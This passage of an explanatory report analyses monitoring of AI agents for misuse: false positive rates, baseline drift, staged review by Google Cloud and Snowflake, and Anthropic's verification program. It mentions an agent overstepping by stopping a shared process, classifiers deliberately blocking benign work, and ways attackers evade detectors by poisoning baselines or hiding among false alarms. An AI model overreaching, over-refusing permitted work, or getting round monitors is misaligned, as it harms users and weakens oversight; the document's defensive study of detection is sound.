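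Axelsson then imagines a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Lowering its recall to 70% reduces the share of true alarms only to 58%. The false positive rate is therefore the main limit on such a system. The same holds in the example above, where perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.07% to 0.09%.

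A later version of the article, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), discusses studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson found no such experiments on intrusion detection, so the 50% level is only a rough guide. The article also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. Someone misusing an agent could similarly benefit from the false alarms that other users trigger.

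### Why a learned baseline ages

Even if a detector reached a false positive rate of 0.008%, that rate might rise as people find new uses for agents. A detector that learns its baseline from past work can flag legitimate work as suspicious because it is unfamiliar. MaMaDroid, by contrast, got worse over time mainly by missing new malware.

New tools are one cause of false alarms. In Zavrak's metadata version, the list of numbers describing a call has one position for each tool in the data. A tool that a company adds later has no position, so the operator must ignore its name or retrain the classifier. Functional categories are more durable if somebody labels the new tool correctly.

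New tasks cause trouble even with familiar tools, as Zavrak's lower scores on unseen tasks suggest. For example, a company might move to another cloud provider and have its agents read and upload every database it owns. The agents may have made each kind of call before, but never in such numbers or in that order. Switching from one programming agent to another can also change the pattern of calls, even if the work stays the same.

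These changes often reach many customers at once. If 1% of the legitimate sessions in the earlier example began using a popular new tool, and the detector flagged all of them, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be true, it could raise only 77 false ones.

Relearning the baseline often would reduce this problem, but Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. An employee who exported a few more customer records each week could eventually make large exports part of the baseline. An operator could have someone check new behaviour before adding it to the baseline, but this would bring back much of the work the detector was meant to save.

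Fixed rules have a similar problem. Axelsson criticises commercial systems with patterns for known attacks that would become unsuitable when new but quite likely kinds of legitimate traffic appeared. Broadening a pattern to catch more variations of an attack also makes it more likely to match legitimate activity.

### Reviewing sessions in stages

One response is to screen every session with methods that need little compute and closely examine only the suspicious ones. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system with three layers. The first uses statistics and small machine-learning models to find unusual sessions. In the second, a language model reads those sessions and produces a verdict and an explanation. If a session needs closer review, the third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

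Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example with an agent that answers questions about a shop's inventory:

1. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool again and again, starting from a different place in the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. It causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule.
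2. The first layer flags the session because of the number and repetition of the calls.
3. The language model reads the full exchange and concludes that the user is systematically scraping the catalogue, which means copying it in bulk.
4. The system reports resource exhaustion, with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

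The example shows why someone might want both layers, since counting calls takes little computing and the language model can explain why the count is high. But an employee preparing for a stocktake, or moving the catalogue to a new website, could make the same requests. The exchange might not include the reason, in which case the recommended limits would interrupt legitimate work. The 95% is also hard to interpret because Google Cloud's overview gives no precision or false positive rate.

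Google's system was in private preview when Help Net Security described it. It analyses sessions without delaying the agent, although an application can use its findings to block later calls. Operators must also record the contents of prompts and responses, so the statistical first layer doesn't avoid the privacy risk of storing text.

Google is working on letting companies write their own definitions of an anomaly and test them on past traffic. A shop could then exempt its annual stocktake and see how many past alarms that would have prevented. The test would be less useful for measuring recall, unless the shop already knew which past sessions were misuse.

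A second stage has to be extremely selective to make up for a weak first one. Suppose the detector in the earlier example passes its 107,000 alarms to a language model that flags 90% of the misuse among them, leaving about 69 of the original 100 cases of misuse. For half the final alarms to be true, the model could wrongly flag only about 69 of the 107,000 legitimate sessions, a false positive rate of 0.065%.

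General-purpose models have fallen far short of this in published tests. At Gemini-3-Flash's rates on ATBench (71% recall and 18% false positives), the second stage would leave about 55 true alarms and 19,000 false ones, a precision of 0.3%. Newer models may do better, but the sessions would also be harder to classify, because the first stage would have removed many of the easy ones. Staging still saves much computation, since the language model processes only about a tenth of the sessions.

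Snowflake's detector also has two stages, but the second one gets more information. A small model screens every session. A more capable model then assesses the flagged ones using facts from outside the log, such as a person's role and permissions. In the company's trial of about 6,000 sessions, the second model cleared the authorised testers because it had this context.

In another trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineering staff, and it flagged three people. Investigation confirmed one case, in which an agent had stopped a process for everyone using a shared cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled listing the machines on a network. That is very few false alarms, but the confirmed case was overreach, so the trial doesn't show whether the detector would catch misuse. Three other models also reviewed every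 session, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. This was a sensible way to look for missed cases, but Snowflake doesn't report how many it found.

The company now runs the detector on about 18,000 sessions a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If misuse occurred in 1 in 10,000 sessions, there would be about two cases a day, and at a flag rate of 0.2%, no more than 5% of the flagged sessions could be misuse. A small team could still investigate 36 sessions a day, but Axelsson doubts that this would be enough, because people may learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong even when they have time to check every alarm.

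### Authorisation and verified access

A second stage can use facts about permission only if someone has recorded them. The record might be an agreement that lists the systems and dates for a security test, or the ticket that assigned a repair. A reviewer who has these documents can check whether the agent stayed within them, which the log alone can't show. Snowflake plans to put ownership, authorisation, the scope of the request and the effect of the action ahead of other evidence when deciding whether to escalate a case.

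A company can keep such records for its own staff, but a model provider has to ask its customers for them, as Anthropic does for some security work. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classes penetration testing, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exploit development as high-risk dual use. Professionals do these things every day, and Anthropic says the legitimate cases are distinguished by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It couldn't yet check this well enough, so it decided to block all such requests on Fable 5.

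Anthropic also blocks some work that it considers benign. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", so they block requests that don't look very clearly safe. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic therefore accepts some false alarms as a deliberate trade-off, and better classifiers would not remove them unless it also narrowed the margin.

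Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page, describes how security professionals can get some of these restrictions relaxed on certain models. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
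| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | None |

Applicants supply evidence that a tool-call log can't contain. Individuals show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and a company's in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Under this program, the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign would have needed documents to support their cover story.

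However, verification mostly establishes who the customer is, and it provides much less information about any particular session. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word that it will get permission for each test. An employee of an approved company could still attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test, and the company's approved status might make the attack look legitimate. Anthropic generally requires people in the program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations.

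The program also takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy. Red Team Access requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Individuals can't apply for it, so a freelance penetration tester has to belong to an organisation that can. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, which could exclude a new firm. Testing a client's systems requires further approval. Even then, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work.

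In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes applying to the program as a user. Claude Code refused a request and displayed an error message that linked to the application and suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued. Approval for dual-use work came a few days later. Although quick for a background check, that is slow for someone dealing with an attack in progress.

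Verified access would remove only some of the false alarms. If security testers caused half of the 107,000 false alarms in the earlier example, and all the testers enrolled, about 53,500 would remain and precision would rise from 0.07% to 0.14%. The program covers only security work, so it would not prevent false alarms about an analyst who exports a company's own customer records.
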